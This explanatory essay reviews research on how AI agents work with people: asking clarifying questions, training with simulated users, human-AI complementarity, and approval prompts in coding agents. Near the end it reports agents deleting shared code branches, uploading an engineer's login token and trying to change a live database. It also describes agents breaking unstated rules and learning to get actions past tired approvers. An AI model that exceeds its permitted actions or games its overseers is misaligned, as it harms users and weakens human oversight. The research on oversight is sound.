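GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 seem to have decided when to ask based more on the tone of the prompt than on what the task required. Most of Haiku's needless questions were about style. Stoisser and colleagues conclude that agents can't reliably tell when to ask. That conclusion is a little too harsh for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which asked no needless questions under the strict prompt and missed 6% of the necessary ones in one set of tasks and 30% in the other.

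Answers helped a lot. Gemini 3 Flash predicted correctly in 43% of the incomplete tasks without asking a question and in 96% after asking one. However, another model answered the questions immediately and truthfully, while a busy manager might take a day to reply or not know the answer.

### Gaps that appear during the work

A single question at the start would miss many of the problems an agent finds later. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't define "quick". Agents could ask a simulated person at any time. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 11% of the gaps when it saw only the task description, and 61% when it could also explore the database.

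On the database tasks, the four models failed to ask about 39–86% of the gaps, and 45–64% of the questions they did ask were irrelevant to any gap. On the programming tasks, they missed 64–76% of the gaps, and 44–74% of their questions were irrelevant. The simulated person recognised only questions about the planned gaps, so some of the questions counted as irrelevant might have been sensible to ask a real engineer.

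Opus solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. Trinh and colleagues attribute the drop to poor judgement about when to ask. But an agent also has to resolve every gap to pass a task. An agent that independently found each of four gaps 61% of the time would find all four in about 14% of attempts. It would do so at least once in three attempts on about 36% of tasks, close to Opus's 39%. Missing a gap may matter less in real work if a wrong guess is easy to fix, though long tasks may also contain more than four gaps.

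Asking more often doesn't always help. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studied software tasks, warns that extra questions can waste users' effort and fill the agent's context with information it can't use. In *LHAW* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro asked questions in only 18% of trials on office tasks, but gained more per question than any other model on any of the tests. Some missing information doesn't matter, because the agent would have succeeded without it.

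An agent could also state an assumption and carry on, which saves the user an interruption. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search for sources and write reports. The agents usually didn't notice when a request lacked detail, but when they did, they usually stated an assumption and continued. In three of four comparisons, the missing detail harmed these reports more than reports by agents that hadn't noticed it. Stating an assumption probably didn't cause the damage, since agents may notice the worst gaps more easily, but it didn't repair the damage either. The citations stayed about as accurate as before, so a user could receive a well-sourced report that doesn't answer their question.

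At the start of a task, users often can't supply the detail an AI needs. Wen and colleagues collected 203 cases in which junior researchers rephrased a question after seeing an agent's answer. In 176 of them, the final version contained information missing from the first. An AI might therefore get a better answer by asking a question halfway through a task than by asking it at the start.

The models in the spring tests are now several versions old, but newer ones still don't ask much. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks with vague or missing information. It combined each model with four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools. Agents asked for clarification in 8.5–10.7% of runs on average with three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% with the fourth. The choice of harness made more difference than the choice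 of model, so a company that builds a product on someone else's model still has a lot of influence over how often the product asks.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by substituting results from runs with complete instructions. When the goal was missing, answers to the questions agents actually asked would have raised their success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%. When a restriction was missing, such as a ban on opening certain files, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks but broke the unstated rule each time, so their success rate was zero. Answers would have raised it to only 3.2%, because the agents rarely asked.

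It seems unfair to blame an agent for not asking about a rule it had no reason to suspect. Agents could have asked when the instructions mentioned the restriction but left its scope unclear, yet they still broke it in about half of those runs. But nothing in the hotel's code would prompt its agent to ask about the wedding contracts. The front-desk manager would have to bring them up herself, and she could do that only if someone showed her the plan before the agent carried it out.

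## How are models trained to work with people?

Agents rarely ask questions, partly because of how developers train them. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat behavior that earned a high reward. What the model learns about people depends on what the reward covers, and the usual rewards do little to encourage it to involve anyone.

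In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model usually scores one reply at a time. Suppose the hotel's front-desk manager asks for a rule on group bookings. A complete draft looks more immediately helpful than a question about wedding contracts, even if the question would save her an hour of rewriting. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that scoring replies one at a time is why models tend to answer directly when they should first find out what the user wants.

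Other rewards come from automatic checks, such as tests that a finished program must pass. *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta (Li, Jin et al., 2026), describes the most common approach as training on fully specified tasks with no person involved. The instructions for these tasks contain everything the model needs, so the answer to a question could never change what it should do. Not asking is the right policy for such tasks, but it's the wrong one when the instructions leave out something important, as when the manager forgets to mention the wedding contracts.

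### Lessons from a cooking game

Researchers found a similar problem with agents trained by self-play, which means learning by playing with copies of themselves. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019) built a simple environment based on the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs share a kitchen and score points together by cooking and delivering food. They compared self-play agents with agents designed to play with a model that imitated people.

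The self-play agents did very well when paired with copies of themselves. They did significantly worse with an imitation of a person than the agents designed for it. The pattern was the same but weaker with real people. The better agents did well mainly because they adapted to what the person was doing.

Self-play, in which a model trains with copies of itself, causes less trouble in a competitive game like chess, because an opponent who plays badly only makes winning easier. When two copies learn to cook together in a shared kitchen, they can settle on a routine, such as always passing onions across the same counter, that fails with a partner who doesn't know it.

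Later researchers gave agents a wider range of partners to practise with, but variety alone wasn't enough. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had practised with many partners, all of them trying to score well. When a person who disliked onions collected only tomatoes, the agent still added onions, and the mixed soups earned no points. The paper proposes adding practice partners with their own preferences, including ones that lower the score.

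*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead trained an agent to work with partners that followed deliberately different routines. In a study with people, using one kitchen layout, it was the only agent tested that beat the average score people got with an expert human partner. The margin just reached statistical significance.

A chef in the game Overcooked has to work out a partner's habits from the partner's moves. A language model can also ask the person it works with questions, which raises the problem of how to reward good ones.

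### Rewarding a reply for what comes after it

Wu and colleagues' method, CollabLLM, rewards a reply according to how the rest of the conversation is likely to go. Training starts from a conversation in progress and a goal, such as a program that passes certain tests. The model writes a candidate reply. A user simulator, which knows the goal and has instructions to write like the user, then responds, and the two continue for a few turns. The training software repeats this to sample several possible continuations, scores each whole conversation, and gives the reply the average score:

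MR(m | h, g) = E[R*(h, m, f | g)]

Here m is the candidate reply, h is the conversation before it, g is the user's goal and f is a simulated continuation. E means the average over continuations, and MR stands for "multiturn-aware reward". The score for a whole conversation is

R* = S − min(λN, 1) + J

S measures how well the final result meets the goal. N is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and λ sets how heavily N is penalized, with the penalty capped at 1. J is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was.

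In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately provides code, but it also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words such as "the", neither of which the user requested. The other reply asks which word-splitting tool the user prefers and how to handle errors. A judge that looks only at the immediate reply rates the first higher because it seems more complete. Checking the code gives both replies a score of zero, since the first reply's code is wrong and the second has none.

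Suppose the simulator continues the conversation three times from each reply. After the first reply, the scores might be −0.1, −0.2 and 0.9, an average of 0.2, because only one conversation ends with the right program. After the question, they might be 1.5, 1.4 and 0.4, an average of 1.1. The question now earns the higher reward even though it solved nothing by itself. These numbers are invented, but Wu and colleagues found the same ordering, with a much clearer preference for the question when they simulated two or three turns ahead. They recommend two turns as a compromise between accuracy and the amount of computation.

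They used the method to train a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on writing documents, coding and mathematics, and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. In tests with simulated users, the trained version that scored highest for interactivity solved 13% of coding problems and 16.5% of maths problems, compared with 11% and 12.5% for the prompted model.

The trained model also asked for clarification when it didn't need to. Training had made it more likely to ask, but only partly better at judging when to. On a separate test of ambiguous and clear questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

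Wu and colleagues then tested CollabLLM with 201 people recruited online, who each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. It cut time by 15.6% compared with the model prompted to ask questions. One participant said that model "asked me the same questions over and over". Of the people who used CollabLLM, 57% rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39% of those who used the original model.

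Participants' comments suggest that some contributed more with CollabLLM. One said that its questions made "you think of things you never thought of", while a user of the original model complained that it agreed with almost everything. This is better evidence than any simulated conversation could give, though the participants were rating their own documents. They also had to continue for at least eight turns, even if they only wanted a quick draft, which probably favoured a model trained for long conversations.

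### Scoring the collaboration as well as the result

An agent trained or tested only on the final product can do well by taking over. A traveller might get an excellent itinerary that she had no part in choosing. *Collaborative Gym* (2024), a framework for running and evaluating joint work between people and agents, therefore collects separate 1-to-5 ratings of the outcome and the person's overall satisfaction. Its tasks are planning trips, analysing tables of data and writing the part of a research paper that reviews earlier work. The researchers looked for people who needed such work done, so that they would care about the result.

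One experiment tests whether having to take turns makes it harder for people to work with an agent. Each participant worked with the agent in a version that required turns, then in the standard version, which didn't, and rated both. Because the standard version always came second, a higher rating for it might partly reflect practice.

Satisfaction is a rough measure of the process, since people can enjoy working with an agent that flatters them. SWE-Together, a set of 109 software tasks reconstructed from real sessions between developers and agents, measures the user's effort instead. A simulated user follows up on the agent's work, and each correction adds 1 to the effort score and each nudge adds 0.2. A low score is good only if the agent also solves the task, because a user who gives up early makes few corrections.

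### Turning finished tasks into conversations

Li and colleagues used SWE-Together to test AutoInteract, a method for creating training data. Logs of real conversations are scarce, and few include an automatic way to check the final answer. Programming exercises have reliable tests but don't involve a user. AutoInteract spreads an exercise's requirements over a conversation with a simulated user and keeps the original tests.

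It first builds models of users from SWE-Chat, a collection of real sessions with coding agents. Each user model has two parts. The first is a general prompt describing how developers behave, for example when they accept work, report a failure or change a requirement. To improve this prompt, a language model reads the start of a real conversation and predicts the user's next message. An evaluator compares the prediction with the real message, and an optimiser rewrites the prompt to reduce the differences.

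The second part is a profile of a user. It records how vague and wordy she is, how often she pushes back or changes her mind, and how gradually she reveals what she wants. There weren't enough real users for large-scale training, so a language model wrote variations on their profiles. The model kept only combinations of traits found among real people, which should prevent implausible users, such as one who is both expert and vague.

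The second phase creates the conversations. A controller picks an exercise and a profile, then plans the conversation. For example, the user might explain a requirement only after seeing a first attempt, or report that a particular input makes the program fail. Unlike the assistant, the simulated user can see the reference solution and the tests, so that its requests stay consistent with them.

An evaluator then checks that the conversation is realistic, fits the profile and doesn't give away the answer. It also checks the difficulty by having two models try to finish the task. The model to be trained must score at most 40%, and a stronger model must score at least 70%. If a conversation fails any check, the controller revises its plan and tries again, up to five times.

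In one case, the user's first message pointed to the code that needed changing, and the weaker model scored 67%, so the task was too easy. The first revision removed the hint but also left out an example file, and the stronger model fell just short of 70%. A third version restored the file and added requests later in the conversation. The weaker model scored 25% and the stronger one 100%, so the conversation went into the training set. Revision raised the share of accepted conversations from 9.4% to 28.1% for self-contained coding exercises, and from 26.6% to 50.9% for repairs to larger programs.

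Li and colleagues trained the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. For comparison, they also trained each version on the original exercises without any conversation. They tested all the models on LiveCodeBench-Pro, a set of competitive programming problems; on a version that presents problems from the same pool over several turns; and on SWE-Together.

| Model | Ordinary problems solved | Problems over several turns solved | SWE-Together runs solved | User's correction effort (lower is better) |
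|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 36.8% | 23.0% | 6.0% | 3.78 |
| 4B, trained on original exercises | 37.1% | 36.7% | 17.0% | 6.73 |
| 4B, trained with AutoInteract | 42.8% | 43.2% | 20.6% | 6.58 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.9% | 37.2% | 34.9% | 2.91 |
| 27B, trained on original exercises | 61.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% | 2.40 |
| 27B, trained with AutoInteract | 60.8% | 50.6% | 38.5% | 3.44 |

The untrained 27B model solved 61% of the ordinary problems but only 37% when the requirements arrived in conversation. Training on the original exercises hardly changed this and made the model worse on SWE-Together, which is fairly direct evidence that practice on complete instructions doesn't teach a model to work with a changing request. AutoInteract closed more than half the gap without hurting performance on ordinary problems.

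However, the largest gains came on the test most like the training. Li and colleagues generated the test's conversations from the same kinds of scenario as those used in training. SWE-Together, which other researchers built, is a more independent check. On that test, the 27B model improved from solving about 76 of 218 runs to 84. The smaller model's improvement, from about 13 runs to 45, is much less likely to be due to chance.

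Less encouragingly, both AutoInteract models needed more corrections than the models they started from. Perhaps their users persisted because they were making progress. Li and colleagues say that interaction took less effort from the user, and the 4B model did need slightly fewer corrections than the one trained on the original exercises. The training reward did not give credit for saving the user effort.

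AutoInteract also gives the model no reward for asking a question. Each conversation ends with the user's last message, and the model in training writes only the final reply and earns a reward based on the tests that reply passes. AutoInteract therefore teaches a model to use what someone has told it over several turns, whereas CollabLLM also rewards it for getting people to say more. The hotel's agent would need both abilities. If the manager brought up wedding contracts halfway through the job, AutoInteract's training should help the agent revise its rules, but it would do less to make the agent ask about contracts before the manager mentioned them.

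### Writing that experts prefer

People can't contribute much to work they can't follow. Li and colleagues, whose paper also examines how human direction helps agents design benchmarks, tried to make models write more like experts. They first found that the usual automatic judges can't recognise good writing. They removed a section from published research papers and had models write a replacement. Language-model judges preferred the replacement to the expert's original in 64–85% of comparisons. When the judges used an ordinary scoring rubric, they preferred the model's version every time. Training models to satisfy these judges would reward the wrong style.

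Li and colleagues improved their scoring rubrics before training the model that writes. One model writes a rubric for each paper, and a judge uses it to score the expert's section and a model's version. Another model then revises the instructions for writing rubrics so that the expert's section scores higher. On papers not used in this process, the experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The later rubrics rewarded leaving things out, whereas the early ones had rewarded sections that crammed in a summary of the whole paper.

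They then trained Qwen3.5-27B to score well on the new rubrics, looked for remaining differences from expert writing, and repeated the process. In a blind comparison using sections of their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model to the original 16 times out of 18. The method worked much less well for Wikipedia articles. On a scale where the human version gets 10, the model's score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, probably because the judge used in training was too weak to tell good articles from bad.

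The comparison measured which text experts liked, but a manager reading an agent's report needs to understand it quickly and spot what is wrong. It may also be harder to find thousands of excellent progress reports to learn from than thousands of good papers.

The main purpose of Humans&, a San Francisco start-up, is collaboration with people. According to Trend Hunter's *Humans& Launches Long-Horizon Multi-Agent Models* (2026), it raised $480 million in its first funding round and plans to use reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve several agents. The company also emphasises memory and understanding of users. Memory would address one complaint about CollabLLM, which sometimes asked people to repeat information they had already given. Humans&'s model Persimmon followed in September 2026.

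### When the user is a simulation

CollabLLM and AutoInteract train models with simulated people, because training requires thousands of conversations and real people would be too slow and expensive. A model trained this way may learn to suit the simulator rather than real people.

Most simulators are chatbots told to play a user, and they tend to keep behaving like chatbots. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with real users, who may be unclear, impatient or reluctant to share information. In their review of earlier work, Li and colleagues add that simulated users write unusually well-organised messages in similar styles, and that a better assistant can be worse at simulating users. This makes sense, since developers train assistants to be helpful and complete, which real users often aren't.

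One response is to train a model specifically to behave like a user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) presents UserLM-8b, which behaves more like real users, who seldom state everything they want at the start. *HumanLM* (2026) argues that most simulators learn only surface features of how people write. It instead trains a simulator to infer the states behind a person's response, with a language model judging how well the inferred states match. That seems the better target for training assistants, because a simulator could copy a user's typing errors perfectly and still be unrealistically patient with a bad plan.

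An unrealistic simulator matters more when the options are close in value. In the word-splitting example, asking was worth 1.1 and guessing 0.2. Suppose a real user abandons the conversation after a question with probability q, and an abandoned conversation is worth −0.1. Asking is then worth 1.1 − 1.2q, which is better than guessing as long as q is below 0.75. But if asking had been worth only 0.3 in the simulator, the limit would be 0.25, and an assistant could easily learn to ask questions that drive people away.

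CollabLLM's reward also doesn't account for delays that real users would notice. It penalizes the model for the words a user reads and writes, but not for the time work stops while the model waits for an answer. The penalty is the same whether a simulated manager answers immediately or a real one answers the next day.

In the Overcooked experiments, agents designed for a model of a person kept an advantage with real players, but a smaller one. Carroll and colleagues also tried an agent that planned its moves by predicting its partner's, and it did better only when they gave it the exact model of that partner. CollabLLM's study with 201 people is more reassuring, since people preferred the assistant even though it was trained with a fairly crude simulator.

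AutoInteract has no comparable study. Its simulated users draw on real histories, but the same model, Kimi-K2.6, played the user and judged whether the conversation was realistic, so its own unrealistic habits could have gone undetected. When Li and colleagues replaced the learned user models with a single fixed prompt, the 4B model's average score across the three tests fell only from 34.0 to 32.0. It fell to 25.0 when they created the conversations without the automatic tests. Realistic users may matter less than correct tasks, or tests with simulated users may be poor at detecting the benefit of realism. The profiles also come from people who use coding agents, and a front-desk manager with no coding experience would probably behave differently.

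Training on real conversations would avoid some of these problems, but if the people approving an agent's actions are tired, the agent could learn to take actions they would otherwise reject.

Another limitation is that the simulated user's goal is settled before the conversation begins, which a more realistic personality wouldn't change. AutoInteract's users can change their requirements, but they always end up wanting the program that passes the original tests. In CollabLLM's writing task, the goal is an existing article, and the reward depends on how closely the finished document resembles it. If the assistant suggested a better ending and the user liked it, the score could fall. Such training can teach a model to draw out what someone already wants. But the hotel manager may not know what she wants for a stranded wedding party until she and the agent have worked through a few cases, and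 neither method rewards the agent for helping her decide.

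## Do people and AI do better together than apart?

Better interfaces and training should help people and AI work together, but whether a pair does well depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a person scores 70 on a task, an AI scores 85, and the two together score 80. The pair scores 10 points higher than the person alone but 5 points lower than the AI alone, so if only the score matters, the AI should work alone.

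A person and an AI show complementarity when together they do better than the better of the two alone, so this pair would need more than 85. Many studies test only whether people do better with AI than without it. That is a much easier test, and a pair can pass it even if the person adds nothing. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) accept the easier test when the AI can't be left to work alone for legal, ethical or safety reasons.

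### When two can beat one

A person and an AI can do better together than either does alone by choosing between their answers, but only if the person is right in some cases where the AI is wrong, and someone can tell which cases those are. For example, if both judge whether each of ten hotel bookings is genuine or fraudulent, the person has to be right about at least one booking that the AI gets wrong, and someone has to recognize that the person's answer is the one to use for that booking.

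| Bookings | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | right | right |
| 7–8 | right | wrong |
| 9 | wrong | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong |

The AI gets eight bookings right and the person gets seven. They disagree about bookings 7, 8 and 9. Someone who always picked the right answer would side with the AI on 7 and 8 and with the person on 9, and get nine right. Someone who tossed a coin at each disagreement would average 7.5, which is worse than the AI alone.

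Always siding with the AI settles two of the three disagreements correctly, so a chooser must get more than two-thirds of them right to beat the AI alone. In general, if only the AI is right in *a* cases and only the person is right in *b*, the chooser must get more than *a*/(*a* + *b*) of these cases right.

If the AI had also been right about booking 9, even a perfect chooser would have gained nothing. Something close to this happened in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, which tested doctors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 cases. Claude diagnosed 36 correctly. In 23 cases, most of the senior doctors were right, and Claude was right in all of those too. With Claude's help, most of the senior doctors were right in 33 cases, which is a large improvement but still three fewer than Claude got right alone.

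Claude had missed one of those 33 cases, and most of the doctors had missed it before. So working together can sometimes exceed a perfect chooser's score, by producing an answer that neither the person nor the AI had at the start.

### What experiments found up to 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, the researchers divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. Pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone.

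Human-AI pairs fell 0.27 short of the better partner alone when people chose from a fixed set of options, but came out 0.19 ahead when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. That gain could be chance, because only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Which partner was stronger mattered more. Pairs gained 0.46 when the person was the better performer alone and lost 0.54 when the AI was. One group of researchers used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was always 73% accurate. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's advice, so they would have done better by accepting all of its answers. People identifying birds in photographs were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with advice.

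Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another, simpler reason may be that the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Someone who mostly keeps her own answers starts near 81% accuracy on the bird task, so switching to the AI's answer in a few of the right cases is enough to do better than either would alone. On the review task, she starts near 55% and has to switch very often just to match the AI.

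Explaining the AI's suggestions, or showing how confident it was, made no significant difference on average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants rarely had a chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. Only 10 of the 74 studies in the meta-analysis told any participants the outcome of their decisions. Pairs given explanations but no such feedback scored 0.31 below the better partner alone, while pairs given both scored 0.30 above.

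That second figure is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. None of the studies varied the feedback, so some other difference between them could explain the result. Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies with more detailed data, and found that people learned to follow a better AI when they had useful signals. Following the AI brings a pair closer to the AI's score, but is not enough to exceed it. Feedback may also be scarce in real work. An engineer who approves an agent's database changes learns that she was wrong only if a bad change breaks something she can see.

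### Newer experiments

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) warns that the meta-analysis mostly covers classifiers, which are much narrower than today's language models. Some of the best newer trials come from medicine, but most used GPT-4, which is also old now.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, some with a language model and some without. Those with the model got almost no benefit from it. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

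*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of GPT-4 designed to collaborate better with physicians. The AI made its own assessment, compared it with the physician's, and listed where the two agreed and disagreed. The 70 physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it went first. The AI alone scored 87% in the main results and 90% in the paper's summary, neither significantly different from the pairs' scores. The new design therefore brought physicians most of the way to the AI's score, but not above it.

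The transcripts also suggested that when the AI went second, the physician's answer influenced its supposedly independent assessment. That would make the two more likely to share mistakes, which would reduce how much they could gain from working together.

Real patients are a harder test than written cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics with 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had help from a language model and for 2.0% of the others. The adjusted estimate slightly favoured the AI, but it was also compatible with no benefit. The trial had no AI-only group, so it tested only whether clinicians do better with AI than without it.

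*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people recruited online, using questions on general knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception, among other things. The model got 68.9% right, while the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it could have added about nine points to the model's score. Choosing by confidence added 0.4 points, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

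Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question on the 122-question test. The improvement came mainly from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Specialists might have caught more of the model's errors.

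Two other experiments had more encouraging results. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed how 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people who could talk to GPT-4o did better than either. Llama-3.1-8B got only 39% right alone, yet it still raised people's scores by about 16 points. People also improved on questions the AI couldn't answer alone.

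Riedl and Weidmann ran a similar analysis on an older experiment in which people saw the AI's advice but couldn't reply to it. Those people gained only 21–38% of what a perfect chooser would have. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working without it. The two experiments used different tasks and different AIs, so conversation may not explain the whole difference. Still, someone who can question a step or supply a missing idea would plausibly gain more than someone who can only accept or reject an answer. A current model would probably get many more of these questions right by itself, leaving less for people to add.

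Skill at working with the AI was partly separate from skill at answering the questions. People who were better at inferring what information the AI had did better with it, but no better alone. A company's best engineer may therefore not be the best person to work with an agent.

The other encouraging result comes from *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), in which people and a language model managed stock with the help of a standard algorithm. Teams averaged 0.534, about 10% more than the better of the person and the language model working alone (0.484).

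Evidence on creative work with newer models is thinner. McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, reports an experiment at Penn State that compared 72 people working with AI to 68 pairs of people. The people with AI produced more, but the human pairs tended to be more creative. The experiment had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether the people improved on what the AI would have written alone.

Another option is to have the person and the AI answer separately and use a formula to combine their answers. Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone* describes a method that weights each judgement by confidence and can outperform both partners, even in tasks where the AI is already better than the person. The method works only if confidence indicates how likely an answer is to be right, which it mostly didn't in Xu and colleagues'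 test. The person's role is also rather small, since she supplies an answer and the formula makes the decision.

### Three ways of working in the loop

Average results can hide large differences in what people do. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026; working paper December 2025) describes a field experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 to decide which brand to recommend and to write a memo to a chief executive. All the consultants had the same tool and task, none received different instructions about how to work with the AI, and all would count as humans in the loop.

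About 60% of the professionals were "cyborgs", who worked with GPT-4 at every stage, breaking the task into parts, challenging its answers and asking it to check them. Another 14% were "centaurs", who decided both what to do and how to do it, and used GPT-4 only for particular jobs. One centaur asked it how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in a spreadsheet. The other 27% were "self-automators", who gave GPT-4 the data and used what it produced. According to *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 44% of the self-automators changed nothing in its output.

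Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Cyborgs and centaurs wrote more persuasive memos than self-automators. Some cyborgs asked GPT-4 to check a wrong answer and were convinced when it confidently defended the answer. Candelon and colleagues also report that centaurs learned more about the subject and cyborgs got better at using AI, while self-automators did neither.

The consultants chose how to work, so the most capable ones may have preferred to do their own analysis. The accuracy ranking also depends on GPT-4's mistakes. If the model had always picked the right brand, self-automators would have been right every time, and centaurs could at best have matched them. The difference in what people learned might persist with a better model, because someone who pastes in data and copies out the answer gets little practice with either model.

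It would be hard to tell from the finished work which of these groups a person belonged to. Candelon and colleagues point out that a cyborg who accepts the final draft after an hour of arguing with the AI can look the same in a company's records as a self-automator who accepts the first draft.

### How people work with a chatbot

Self-automators seem to be a minority in ordinary chatbot use too. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026, labelled by an AI model. In 72% of the conversations, the person led and the AI assisted. The AI did the work with little or no human input in 18%, but that share ranged from 59% for making slide presentations to 5% for personal medical guidance.

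About 37% of the conversations in Stanford HAI's *Humans and AI Engage in Meaningful Collaborations* were at least "consequential", meaning, for example, that they affected outsiders or were hard to undo. The paper reports the figure as 56% of all the collaborations, but that leaves out the third of conversations that involved no task with clear stakes.

People used Claude's output unchanged in 21% of the lowest-stakes tasks and 13% of the highest-stakes ones. They significantly reworked it in 60% of consequential tasks, but in only 52% of those with the highest stakes, where they asked for explanations more often. Shao and colleagues worry that this weakens oversight where it matters most. It could also be sensible, since people need to understand a document such as a legal filing before they change it.

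About half of the conversations contained what Shao and colleagues call friction, such as a vague request or a wrong answer that slowed the user down. When people challenged the model's reasoning, the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning in 81.5% of conversations. When they corrected a factual error, it did in 76.8%. People who only reworded their request tended to do less well.

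Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that people find this kind of collaboration useful for improving their work. They may well be right, but the study didn't measure the finished work or compare it with what Claude would have produced alone. The labels are also uncertain, because Shao and colleagues checked each type against their own judgement on ten conversations and adjusted the model's instructions until it agreed with them on all ten. The study covers a chatbot and excludes agents such as Claude Code, which can do far more between human messages.

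### When the AI is right almost every time

Suppose an AI now judges 980 of 1,000 bookings correctly and a person judges 700 correctly, including half of the 20 that the AI gets wrong. They disagree on 300 bookings, and the person is right on ten of those. Someone who always picked the right answer when they disagreed would raise accuracy from the AI's 98% to 99%. But someone who picked the right answer in 95% of the disagreements would lower it to 97.5%, because the AI is already right in almost 97% of them.

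It might still be worth involving the person where a few mistakes do far more harm than the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues give radiology and bail decisions as examples. The hotel would have to know in advance where the most harmful mistakes are likely, but that is easier than knowing where the AI is wrong.

Accuracy scores also leave out much of what people contribute. In most of these experiments, the person and the AI answered the same question from the same information, and the researchers already knew the right answer. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial, for example, received a typed case that included the patient's history, examination and test results. In a clinic, somebody has to examine the patient and decide what to ask, but such a trial doesn't measure how well physicians do this.

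*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that complementarity can come from different information or objectives, as well as from different mistakes. For example, the front-desk manager may be the only one who knows about the wedding contracts. When she decides whether stranded guests should get a refund, there is no predetermined right answer to score her decision against.

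An experiment could test whether private information justifies keeping the hotel manager involved. Researchers would give managers facts that the AI lacks, then compare an AI alone, an AI with a page of the manager's notes, and an AI that works with the manager throughout. If the AI did as well with the notes as with the manager, the hotel would need her for perhaps an hour, to write them. If it did worse with the notes, the difference would measure what she can contribute only after she has seen the work.

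## Do people catch an agent's mistakes when they approve its actions?

In most experiments on complementarity, people had time to think about the question they were given. But someone supervising a coding agent often gets a one-line command to allow or refuse.

A language model can't run a command by itself. It writes a request that names a tool and says how to use it, and the software around the model carries out the request. Before running it, the software can check the request against a list of rules. If the rules neither allow nor block it, the software shows the user an approval prompt and waits. If the user allows the command, the software runs it and returns the output to the model. If she refuses, the model receives the refusal and can try something else. She can often also choose not to see prompts for similar commands again.

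Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. This was the cautious choice because an agent can do damage long before anyone reads its finished code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents inside the company in which agents deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. The agents were trying to help but went further than the user intended. A prompt before each command lets a person stop such an action even if nobody foresaw it.

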